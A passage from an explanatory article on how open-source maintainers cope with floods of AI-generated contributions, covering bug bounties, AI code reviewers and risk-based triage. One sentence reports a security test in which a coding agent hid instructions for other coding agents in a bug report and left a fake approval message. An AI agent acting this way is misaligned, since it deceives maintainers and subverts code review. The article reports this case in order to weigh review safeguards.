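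Deposits aren't among the six kinds of response that Treude and Baltes found, so the case for them is still theoretical. There is some evidence about the reverse arrangement, in which projects pay people who report flaws. If a reward is $500 and a report has a 5 percent chance of earning it, sending one brings in $25 on average and may cost less than a dollar. Leidel, whom Willison quotes, wrote that the project behind the file-transfer program curl had to end its rewards after the share of reports it could confirm fell below 5 percent.

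### AI reviewers

AI review is the closest thing to adding capacity for human attention. Suppose a project receives 100 pull requests, of which ten are good, as in Leidel's estimate. If an AI reviewer passes 90 percent of the good requests and 10 percent of the bad, the maintainers read nine good ones and nine bad ones instead of all 100. The project loses one good contribution, whose author may not come back. If agents later send five times as many requests of the same quality, the maintainers will have 90 to read.

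The best evidence that AI review can work comes from He and colleagues, who found that AI reviewed most of the company's changes without a visible rise in reversals. But the employees who wrote those changes had no reason to deceive the reviewer. In the British security test, the agent hid instructions for other coding agents in a bug report and left a fake message saying that its change had been approved. An AI reviewer may also overlook the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the change if both run on the same model, which is a reason to use a different model for review.

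Automatic reviews can also create more reading. At the company in He and colleagues' study, review programs wrote about half of all comments. AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer than others to get from the first human review to merging, even after allowing for their size.

Many of the proposals that Treude and Baltes reviewed would use software to sort changes by risk, so that people read the dangerous ones closely and the rest lightly or not at all. A person would check a change to how passwords are verified, but might not check a corrected spelling mistake. This would save the most attention where most changes are harmless and the software can recognise them reliably. Fourteen of the 50 documents describe such a system, but none tested whether it improves reviews.
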